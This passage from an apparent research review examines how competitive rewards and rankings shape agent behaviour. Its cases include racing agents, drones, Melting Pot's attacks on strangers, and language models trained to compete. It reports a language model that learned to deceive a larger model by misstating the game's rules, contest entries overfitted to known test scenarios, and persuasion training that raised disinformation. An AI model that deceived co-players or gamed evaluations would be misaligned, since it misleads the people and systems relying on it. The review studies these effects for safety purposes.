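| Human team's points | 86 | 52 |
| GT Sophy's penalties for contact | 2, plus 1 warning | 2 at Sarthe |
| Human team's penalties | 1 for contact | 1 at Sarthe, plus 2 warnings |

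The points in each event add up to 156, so the contest between the teams was zero-sum. GT Sophy won the rematch easily, but not by collecting fewer penalties for contact. It probably improved by driving better, since the team had enlarged the network and revised the training between the events. Two events are too few to show whether the agents' conduct changed. The agents also learned legal ways to hinder opponents, such as blocking and disrupting the slipstream of a following car.

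The team considered more than winning when choosing which agents would race. It saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by measures including lap times and collisions. The remaining policies raced each other under the public event's points system, and a committee weighed their scores against collision counts and test drivers' opinions. For the crowded start at Sarthe in October, the team used a better-behaved policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a more competitive one.

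### Later racing agents

Lee and colleagues' agent uses a camera view of the track instead of receiving other cars' exact positions. In races against 19 built-in drivers at Sarthe, it spent more time touching other cars than either a human champion or a version of GT Sophy, which receives exact positions. The difference between the two agents probably reflects how well each could judge distances more than how willing each was to collide.

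In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the reward functions from a short instruction to win races while obeying the rules and maintaining good sportsmanship. The researchers checked whether the trained agents kept their contact time and time off course within limits set by the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten agents passed when a person commented on the best agent after each round of training, but only three of ten passed when a language model gave the comments. Some may have failed by cutting corners rather than by hitting cars, but a written request for sportsmanship was not enough to produce it reliably.

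Racing drones have learned to obstruct each other too. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) gave a drone 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its rival and 50 for completing a lap first. On a six-gate track, a drone that leads for the whole lap earns 110 points and one that trails earns 30, before small deductions. The reward has no term for blocking, but a drone can earn more by holding its rival back.

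In one real race, the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. When the opponent had crashed, a drone took a safer line through the same part of the course. Drones also slowed from an average of 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second once their opponent was out. The risky flying therefore seems to have been a response to competition, although Pasumarti and colleagues show only one such block and do not count how many occurred.

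Blocking was also linked to collision risk in a simulation of cars that planned their moves instead of learning them. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) encouraged blocking by adding a reward for staying ahead. The most effective blocking method took no account of the following car and carried the highest risk of a collision.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained drones with a much weaker incentive to be ahead. In a four-drone race, moving up one place added 0.0025 points per step, while progress at top speed earned about 0.44. The drones also lost points for flying too close to each other. In simulated races against copies of themselves, they crashed 23.30% of the time, compared with 77.99% for drones trained alone. The drones trained alone could not see their rivals, so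 their crashes were not attacks.

Even so, the drones trained alone won the largest share of races against a mixture of opponents, because they were fast when they survived. Geles and colleagues note that these drones might be the better choice if only first place counted. A contest's scoring rule can therefore favour dangerous behaviour even among agents that ignore each other.

### How a ranking can reward spite

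Researchers also use tournaments to compare strategies for games about cooperation, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that ranking entrants can give them a reason to harm each other. Oesterheld analyzes the incentives but reports no experiment on how often entrants would act on them.

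Suppose each entrant plays every other, and occasionally has the chance to cost its opponent 100 points. Using it is free, and the opponent cannot detect it and so cannot retaliate. An entrant who gets a dollar per point has no reason to do this. An entrant who gets a prize for its rank does, because the opponent may fall below it. The totals in this example are an illustration:

| What entrant A does | A's points | B's points | C's points | A's pay at $1 per point | A's rank |
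|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms nobody | 2,950 | 3,000 | 2,400 | $2,950 | 2nd |
| Harms B for free | 2,950 | 2,900 | 2,400 | $2,950 | 1st |
| Harms B at a cost of 20 points | 2,930 | 2,900 | 2,400 | $2,930 | 1st |
| Harms C for free | 2,950 | 3,000 | 2,300 | $2,950 | 2nd |

In the third row, A's sacrifice is instrumental, like that of the orchard agent rewarded for its lead.

Paying entrants by score would remove the problem, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. It would reward people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling regulations. Much of the reward is also prestige, which goes to the winner however the organisers divide the money.

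With only two entrants, a ranked contest is zero-sum. As more enter, harming a random opponent helps less, because that opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, the contest between them is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

However, an entrant that can harm everyone it meets does not need to recognise its main rival. In a tournament of 40, it could lower each of its 39 opponents' scores by 100 points and so gain 100 points relative to each of them. As in the population-size condition for spite, this improves its relative score as long as it loses less than 100/39, or about 2.6, points per act. More entrants lower that limit, but do not remove the incentive when the entrant loses no points by harming others. If all 40 did this, each would lose 3,900 points and the ranking would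 stay the same.

In a model from *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024), entrants also have more reason to harm many rivals than to harm only one. An entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total output, and sabotage lowers a rival's output. If five entrants each produce 10, each has a 20% chance. An entrant that halves one rival's output raises its own chance by 2.2 percentage points, to 22.2%. If it has already halved the output of three rivals, halving the fourth's adds 4.8 points and brings its chance to 33.3%. Because each act adds more than the last, an entrant that finds it worthwhile to sabotage one rival has even more reason to sabotage the others.

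Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without lowering one's own score much. More complex games might offer many. Ranking is harmless if the competitors cannot affect each other. *ArenaRL* (2026), for example, ranks a language model's own attempts at a task, but the attempts are made separately, so the model cannot use one to sabotage another.

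### Splitting the entrants into two groups

To remedy this, Oesterheld proposes randomly dividing the entrants into groups A and B. Everyone in group A plays everyone in group B, and nobody plays within their own group. The organisers then rank each group separately. An entrant in group A competes for rank only with others in A, whom it never meets, so reducing an opponent's score by 100 points cannot improve its position. Conference organisers can use the same principle by not letting authors review papers that compete with their own.

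The split makes the results less precise because each entrant faces fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each would normally face 39. Oesterheld says the split reduces this to 19, though an even split would give each entrant 20. If the results against different opponents are independent, the uncertainty in an entrant's average score grows by about 40%. This loss of precision matters more in small tournaments, where spite is also a greater concern.

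The remedy can also fail if outsiders merge the rankings. They could run their own full tournament with the published strategies, or call the highest scorer across both groups the real winner. If that title brought prestige, entrants would again have a reason to harm their opponents. Comparing scores across the groups is unfair in a small tournament, because the two leaders faced different opponents, but it becomes more reasonable as the number of entrants grows.

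Organisers could make merging harder by publishing less. If they gave each score only relative to the best in its group, outsiders might still recover the difference between the groups by finding nearly identical strategies in both, such as two that always defect. Publishing only the order within each group would prevent this, but it would hide whether second place was close to first. It could also worsen a problem that the split does not solve, which is that entrants may prefer a small chance of coming first to a reliably good score.

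The same split could be useful in training schemes that keep the agents with the best results. Researchers could test it by letting agents inflict the 100-point loss, then training one population with a single ranking and another with two groups. If the argument is right, agents in the first population should learn to inflict the loss more often, and to keep doing so when they lose a point or two themselves.

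## Tests with co-players the agents have not met

In most of the experiments described so far, agents played with the co-players they had trained with. An agent that attacks those co-players might not attack strangers, and a peaceful group might not stay peaceful when a stranger attacks it. Melting Pot, a collection of tests from DeepMind, places agents in the game they trained on with co-players they have not met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced about 85 tests in 21 games, and *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the collection to more than 250 tests in over 50 games.

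### Residents and visitors

The agents under test are the focal population. They can train in a game for as long as their developers like. Only in the test do they meet the background population, a set of agents that the researchers prepared separately. A scenario combines one game with one background population, and no agent learns during it. The main types are:

- Resident mode, where focal agents outnumber the strangers. This tests whether a group keeps working when newcomers arrive.
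- Visitor mode, where the strangers outnumber the focal agents. This tests whether an agent can cope in a group with different habits.
- Universalization mode, where there are no strangers and one trained policy controls every player. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The result of a scenario is the average return of the m focal agents:

F = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

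Because returns differ greatly between games, the researchers rescale F so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on that scenario. The scale is rough because in some scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which makes the other agents' scores look too high.

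### Aggressors in Territory: Rooms

The game Territory: Rooms has nine players, who each start in their own room. The resource is the walls, which a player claims by touching them or firing a claiming beam. The beam reaches two squares, so it can also take a neighbour's side of a thick wall. In the 2021 version, a claimed wall starts to produce reward after 100 steps, and then does so about once every 100 steps on average.

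Players also have a damaging beam that permanently destroys a wall in two hits. A player removed by the beam stays out for the rest of the episode, and its walls become free for others to claim. *Melting Pot 2.0* requires two hits to remove a player and shortens the wait for reward to 25 steps.

The players can easily avoid fighting, because each can keep its own room. But a player might gain a neighbour's walls by invading, and invading leaves its own room undefended. This gives others a reason to enter that room, so one attack can lead to several more.

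The background agents in this game had no special reward for attacking, but Leibo and colleagues trained them alongside agents whose special reward for attacking had made them extremely aggressive and destructive. The background agents became fairly aggressive too, but still mainly tried to claim walls. *Melting Pot 2.0* explains that the researchers chose this method to produce agents that fight but still pursue the game's real reward.

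Aggression can therefore spread to agents that get no reward for it, probably because striking first is worthwhile when neighbours attack and a removed player never returns. In the visitor scenario, eight of these background agents share the map with one focal agent. Leibo and colleagues expect the eight to fight among themselves, even though the agents rewarded for attacking that they trained with are absent. They may be repeating what they learned in training, since their policies no longer change. Training them further among peaceful neighbours would show whether they stop.

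The table gives the average return per focal agent. A3C, OPRE and V-MPO are learning algorithms. Selfish agents trained on their own rewards, while prosocial agents shared rewards during training and so learned to raise the group's average.

| Focal agents | With their training group | Eight, visited by one aggressor | One, visiting eight aggressors | Nine copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
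| A3C, selfish | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 | 230.2 |
| A3C, prosocial | 199.4 | 160.4 | 12.9 | 189.8 |
| OPRE, selfish | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 | 192.6 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 112.2 | 70.6 | 15.3 | 134.6 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 233.3 | 161.5 | 4.3 | 220.6 |
| Exploiter | – | 203.8 | 273.4 | – |
| Random actions | 10.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 10.2 |

Agents that have forgotten how to defend themselves should do well with their training group but badly when an aggressor joins. An overly aggressive agent should do badly when every other player is a copy of it, because they all attack each other.

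A single aggressor lowered the returns of the eight selfish A3C agents by about 50 points each, or about 400 points in total, which is more than one player normally earns. Part of this loss may come from destroyed walls and from fights that the invasion set off among the residents. These agents still scored 0.91 on the rescaled measure, compared with 0.09 when one of them visited eight aggressors.

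None of the trained agents did well as a lone visitor, though doing well was possible, since the exploiter scored 273.4. According to Leibo and colleagues, the best approach in that scenario is often to wait for a battle and then invade the areas whose owners are gone, so a high score does not mean that an agent is peaceful.

The selfish V-MPO agents' results are harder to explain. Over-aggression could explain their low return among copies of themselves, but then eight of them should also have done badly when an aggressor joined. Instead, their return more than doubled. The returns alone cannot explain this, but a record of which agents hit which others would help.

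Prosocial training had no consistent effect in Territory: Rooms. It greatly helped V-MPO agents when they were with their training group but hurt the other two kinds of agent. In a 16-player version of the commons game, prosocial A3C agents collected 51.2 apples each when playing among themselves, and selfish ones collected 16.1. But the prosocial agents had not learned to protect the apples from outsiders, only to cooperate with each other. When six of the 16 players were unfamiliar agents that fired often and overharvested, the prosocial agents' return fell to 5.5, while the selfish agents still got 16.7.

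In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 among themselves and selfish ones earned 7.1. But when a single agent joined seven strangers that always tried to cooperate, the selfish agent earned 30.9 and the prosocial one 5.7, because agents score highly in this scenario by exploiting the strangers. Prosocial agents had lower average scores than selfish ones in both versions of Melting Pot, partly because some scenarios reward taking advantage of others.

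### How harm to strangers escapes the score

Melting Pot's main score leaves out the background agents' rewards. If each room in Territory: Rooms yields 200 points, and eight focal agents remove the only background agent and share its room, their average rises from 200 to 225. The total for all nine players is still 1,800, but the background agent's share falls from 200 to zero. In reward-mixing terms, the score gives full weight to other focal agents and none to background agents.

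In some scenarios, the designers recommend removing a stranger. In one 2021 scenario of Territory: Open, a similar game without separate rooms, eight focal agents meet a stranger that claims a lot of territory but rarely fires. Leibo and colleagues write that the right response is often to shoot it early so that the others can divide the walls.

*Melting Pot 2.0* adds unfamiliar co-players that do nothing. They never claim walls or attack, so an agent that removes one of them gains little except protection it does not need. These scenarios could help detect pointless harm, but their purpose in the suite is to test whether agents take advantage of the unclaimed walls. In Territory: Rooms, an agent acting at random did better among eight inactive co-players than some trained agents did.

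*Melting Pot 2.0* considers scoring the total return of all players instead, but this would always be zero in a zero-sum game. Both versions suggest the strangers' average return as a secondary measure. When Leibo and colleagues calculated it, strangers generally did better with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. But their calculation left out resident scenarios, which have few strangers to average over and where a group of focal agents can most easily gang up on a stranger.

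A stranger's return is still only an indirect measure of harm, because it also falls when an agent simply claims free walls faster. A more direct test would record three things:

- Hits on strangers, and whether each stranger had attacked first.
- The stranger's loss, which is its return alongside a peaceful reference agent minus its return alongside the tested agent. An empty place would be a worse baseline, because even a peaceful player takes some of the walls.
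- The cost to the agent, which is what it would have earned if it could not fire at strangers, minus what it did earn.

The numbers in this table are an illustration:

| Agent | Hits on stranger | Stranger's loss | Cost to agent | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Peaceful but slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Invades for territory | 2 | 180 | −60 | 260 |
| Attacks for no gain | 2 | 180 | 10 | 190 |

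Melting Pot's score uses only the last column, so it ranks the invader first and gives the slow peaceful agent the same score as the one that attacks for no gain. The peace measure from the commons game does not capture all three quantities either. Together, the three quantities would show that the invader's harm is instrumental and that the last agent gave up 10 points to do harm, whether out of spite or habit.

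### What won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023. The organisers wanted to encourage agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit others, but they ranked entries by the focal agents' average return. The contest used four games, including Territory: Rooms and a version of Cleanup. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best existing baseline agent.

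The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each game, with no learning. In Territory: Rooms, its agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and claiming shots so that they can recognise one another. They treat any neighbour that does not perform the sequence as a stranger. From step 70, they break through walls to reach unclaimed areas and areas held by strangers. They also hunt the strangers, staying out of their line of fire and taking advantage of the delay after each shot the strangers fire.

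Several other leading entries included attacks. One team wrote that players "should be extremely aggressive", and used a similar method to avoid attacking its own agents. Another gave its agents 1 point for removing a player and 0.75 for claiming a wall. A third wrote rules that made the agent guard its own room at first and invade poorly claimed rooms after step 200. Because the developers programmed or rewarded these attacks, the attacks show what the contest's scoring encouraged, not what agents learn unprompted. Entrants did not play each other, so the attacks could not improve a team's rank by harming its rivals.

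A fifth team's training gives a little evidence about whether agents harm others when they aren't rewarded for it. The team first trained one agent among eight players that did nothing, with extra rewards for claiming walls. The agent learned to break into other rooms and claim their walls, and it ignored the other players. In the next stage, the team added a second learning agent and a reward for hitting others. The first stage fits the view that agents leave others alone when attacking brings no benefit, but the team describes the behaviour without counting hits.

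Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, especially when the teams' entries used hand-written rules. In one recorded match, two focal agents killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. This cooperation at an outsider's expense counted as a success under the contest's scoring.

The best entries were also partly tuned to the known scenarios. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the winning team repeatedly adjusted its rules after seeing where they did badly. The final evaluation used 51 held-out scenarios, but for ten days beforehand teams could get scores on 12 of them and change their agents in response. The other 39 were completely new, but Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended. The top two teams did very well in a few games and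 badly in others.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to see whether the top entries had won through social ability. They used labels for what each scenario required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and kept seven that were associated with lower scores. In their model, each entry has one probability of success, ρ, for every absent requirement and a separate probability, θ, for each requirement that is present. The expected score in a scenario is the product of these seven probabilities. For example, an entry with ρ = 0.95 and θ = 0.5 for reciprocity would average 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario with none of the requirements, but 0.95⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 in one that required only reciprocity.

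The highest-scoring entries had higher values of ρ, so they did especially well in scenarios that did not require these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have exploited gaps in the evaluation. The evidence is limited because some requirements appeared in only a few scenarios, and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly. The estimates also measure social ability rather than harm, so an entry could have a low estimate for reciprocity without ever attacking anyone.

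### The Concordia contest for language models

A successor contest in 2024 replaced grid worlds with conversations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings in which a language model acting as game master decides what happens after each move. Merchants haggle over fruit, for example, and workers decide whether to join a strike. Scenarios again have resident and visitor modes. All 25 teams used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote code that controlled the model's memory and how it approached each decision.

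Smith and colleagues propose scoring an agent by the proportion of players who end up cooperating. This should make exploiting strangers less attractive than under Melting Pot's score, but it still does not measure how much an agent's behaviour harmed them. The analysis comes closest to measuring aggression by having a language model read the transcripts and rate each agent's aggressiveness from 1 to 5. However, an agent that politely persuades a stranger to accept a terrible deal could get a low rating.

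The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible result. Only five entries did clearly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. The best entries differed from this agent most in their ability to persuade, while the lowest-scoring entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the strike setting, for instance, a worker may need to stop others from undermining the strike by working for a day's wages. This tests how agents respond to selfishness in others, but not whether they harm strangers themselves.

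Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which used 14 held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues say this may mean the entries were fitted to the practice scenarios. Some low scores also came from the language model producing text unrelated to the task. The model was small even by 2024 standards, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would behave with unfamiliar co-players.

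## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to compete

Teams in the Concordia contest could not change the language model itself, but other researchers have trained language models directly on games where the players' interests conflict. Unlike the small networks in Gathering, these models have already learned from a huge amount of human writing. Developers have usually trained them to be helpful too, so they might start out cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether such habits last when a model learns to increase only its own reward, and found that the models ended up greedy in all three of their games.

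### Three games about sharing

The first game is a 10-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In every round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and labelled the actions A and B so that models could not simply repeat text about the game from their training data.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to a player, and both players see all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants to keep. If the two claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.

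Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message before claiming coins. The game then reveals both hands and both claims.

Two players do best in this game by telling the truth and giving every coin to whoever values it more, which earns each of them an average of 50 points per round. If the player with the losing hand claims all ten coins anyway, each player gets five coins, so the one with the losing hand gains 5 points and the other loses 50. Players can't tag or remove each other in these games, so they do harm by taking things that are worth much more to someone else.

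### What multi-agent GRPO compares

Piche and colleagues trained the models in self-play with a method called multi-agent GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It plays the same game several times with the same random events, such as the same sequence of hands, so that differences in the results come from the players' choices. It then scores each action by its advantage:

advantage = agent's return in this game − its average return in the other games of the group

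The return is the agent's discounted reward from that round onward. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For example, suppose an agent's returns in four games are 200, 250, 300 and 350. Its advantage in each game is its return minus the mean of the other three, which gives 200 − 300 = −100 in the first game and 350 − 250 = 100 in the last. The calculation does not use the co-player's returns, so the advantages would be the same whether the co-player earned nothing or 500 in every game.

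The "relative" in GRPO's name means that it compares a model's own sampled attempts with each other. It does not by itself reward beating co-players. With an ordinary selfish reward, GRPO ignores the effect on the co-player, so a gain of 5 points counts as an improvement even if the co-player loses 50. When Piche and colleagues instead used the sum of both players' rewards, the agents cooperated almost perfectly. The same method would train a model to beat its rivals if the reward were for winning.

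### Greedy play in every model family

The researchers trained models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. All of them ended up with roughly the same payoffs as greedy play in all three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above that level and drifted down. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models began with low scores and went straight to greedy play. Training eroded existing cooperation in some cases, but in others the models cooperated little to begin with.

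Agents in Split No-Comm learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including items their co-player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators are the agents trained on the summed reward.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
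| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy and cooperator | 50.6 | 17.5 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which fear (P − S), at 10 points, is a much stronger motive for defecting than greed (T − R), at 0.7. An agent that exploits a cooperator gains only that 0.7 points, while the cooperator loses 32.4. Under reward mixing, a weight of just over 0.02 on the co-player's reward would make this exploitation unprofitable.

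The trained cooperators were also easier to exploit than the game's rules made necessary. They averaged 17.5 points against a greedy agent, while a player that always claimed all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one would average 25.

An agent can act this way without hostility. Claiming more coins never lowers its own payoff in that round, so if it cares only about its own points, it has no immediate reason to hold back.

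### Misleading a larger model

Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which did not learn. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

One of its methods was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. The larger model accepted this. In the example printed in the paper, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider that its co-player might be deceiving it. A model trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, learned a similar trick after about 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one run.

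The agents trained in self-play had not lied about their hands, probably because lying to a greedy copy of themselves achieved nothing. Such a copy claims every coin whatever it is told, whereas GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins when the agent persuaded it to. If so, the agent lied to GPT-OSS-120B as a means of getting more coins.

Both victims used low reasoning effort, and newer models are much more capable. The experiment shows that this training can find a co-player's weakness, but not that every model has the same one.

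### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It replaces the advantage in the training update with:

credit = A + β × γ × B × H

Here A is the agent's advantage from an action and B is the co-player's advantage at the same point. H is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds weighted more heavily, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The method assumes that co-players tend to choose whatever gives them more reward, so an agent can influence them by making some of their choices more rewarding than others.

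Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and there has been one earlier round, so H is 0.9 times the agent's advantage in that round. These numbers are an illustration:

| Agent's advantage last round | Agent's advantage now (A) | Co-player's advantage now (B) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | +3 | +3.86 |
| −2 | −1 | +3 | −5.86 |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | +3.86 |

After a good round, training reinforces an action that helps the co-player but leaves the agent somewhat worse off, and after a bad round it discourages the same action. In the last row, it reinforces an action that hurts both players. Someone who saw only that round might mistake the action for spite, but its purpose in training is to make exploitation unprofitable.

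The three games cannot test for spite, because an agent never loses points in a round by defecting or claiming more in that round.

The method mostly worked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. The table gives average points per round in the other games, over eight training runs.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
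|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split failed and ended in greedy play. If those agents earned 27.5 points with their own copies, the other six would have averaged about 46.3, close to the maximum of 50. The failures may also explain why the agents seem to take advantage of cooperators in this game. If the two failed agents treated cooperators as the ordinary greedy agents did, the other six and their partners would each have earned about 43 points.

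In Split No-Comm, two runs likewise stayed at the greedy level. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to write its answers stopped matching those used in training, which led to bad updates and malformed answers. The problem may therefore be partly technical. It may also be hard to avoid with other models, since all three runs with Olmo 3 broke down and produced malformed text.

Removing the extra term by setting β to zero made the agents greedy in every run, even though they still trained against a mixture of their own past versions. Such training had made Bansal's wrestlers more robust, but here it did not produce cooperation by itself. Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

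Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, using the same method and selfish reward that had produced the agent that misled GPT-OSS-120B. The new agents learned to cooperate because their co-players punished greed. What a model learns from selfish training therefore depends heavily on how its co-players respond.

### Zero-sum games as reasoning practice

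Some researchers train language models on contests to improve their reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play on three games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), and Simple Negotiation, where players trade resources they value differently.

Since one role often has an advantage, such as moving first, SPIRAL compares each result with a running average for that role in that game. Without this correction, models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

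Training on the games improved scores on mathematics and general reasoning, although the games contained no such problems. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks. The imitation models, included for comparison, learned from 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
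| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The improvements were much smaller for the last two models, which had already had more training. Liu and colleagues found that some habits of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics, especially working through a problem case by case. The models did this in 72% of the game reasoning examined late in training and in 71% of the mathematics solutions.

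*GameSmith* built new games from templates based on SPIRAL's three games. Most of its reasoning gains came from training models to imitate a larger model's play. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 1.7 points more than training on the same amount of reasoning data unrelated to games. Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points for each of the four models that Li and colleagues tested. A developer worried about side effects could skip self-play and keep most of the benefit, although a model that imitates competitive play might still pick up competitive habits.

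Some other training contests, like the negotiation games in *GameSmith*, reward agents for finishing ahead of their opponents in bargaining. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, trained models on Two Dollar, a game where players negotiate over a fixed sum and the one with the higher payoff wins. An agent gets the same win for taking $1.01 as for taking $1.99. In their Negotiation game, a trade that adds 3 to an agent's holdings and 5 to its rival's can turn a win into a loss. These relative-ranking objectives reward an agent for refusing deals that would benefit both sides.

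All three studies evaluate the trained models on reasoning benchmarks and by their win rates in games. Neither measure shows how a model would treat others outside a competition.

SPIRAL comes closest to testing conduct, using an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead another about which of several statements is true. Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 49.6% to 84.0%. However, an ordinary instruction-following version of the model won 75.5% without this training, and a model trained only on noughts and crosses won 79.9%, so much of the improvement may come from better general play. Because the game calls for deception, the results also cannot show whether a model would deceive anyone unprompted.

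The games that Piche and colleagues used could help here. Researchers could have SPIRAL or GameSmith models play Trust-and-Split before and after training, without letting them learn during play, and compare how often the models lie or claim coins that their co-player values more.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models competed to persuade an audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, then each chose the version they preferred.

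In one training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict what each person thought of the two versions. Both methods are simpler than GRPO but, like GRPO, compare a model's own attempts. Here the comparison is competitive, because a message succeeds only if the audience prefers it to another.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in the messages, and people checked a sample of its judgements. The table shows the share of messages that had each problem before and after training with text feedback, and the relative change in brackets.

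| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% to 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% to 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+39.8%) |

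The relative changes can make the effects seem larger than they are. The 188.6% rise means about 31 more posts with disinformation per thousand. That would matter on a platform with millions of posts, but the checker still found no disinformation in more than 95% of the trained model's posts.

Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell with training, while the audience came to prefer its posts slightly, so posts could become more popular without becoming less accurate. Llama's rate was much higher than Qwen's before training and still a little higher afterward.

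El and Zou argue that greater competitive success comes with worse behaviour, but Qwen's behaviour worsened with almost no gain in success when it learned only to imitate winning sales pitches. Misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its pitches won just 50.08% of comparisons with the original model's. Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, regardless of which pitches won. Training another model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much.

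The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the Llama model with that gain. The 14.0% figure comes from the version trained with text feedback, whose sales rose slightly less. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

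People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasion was not limited to simulated customers. These comparisons do not show whether the descriptions were more misleading.

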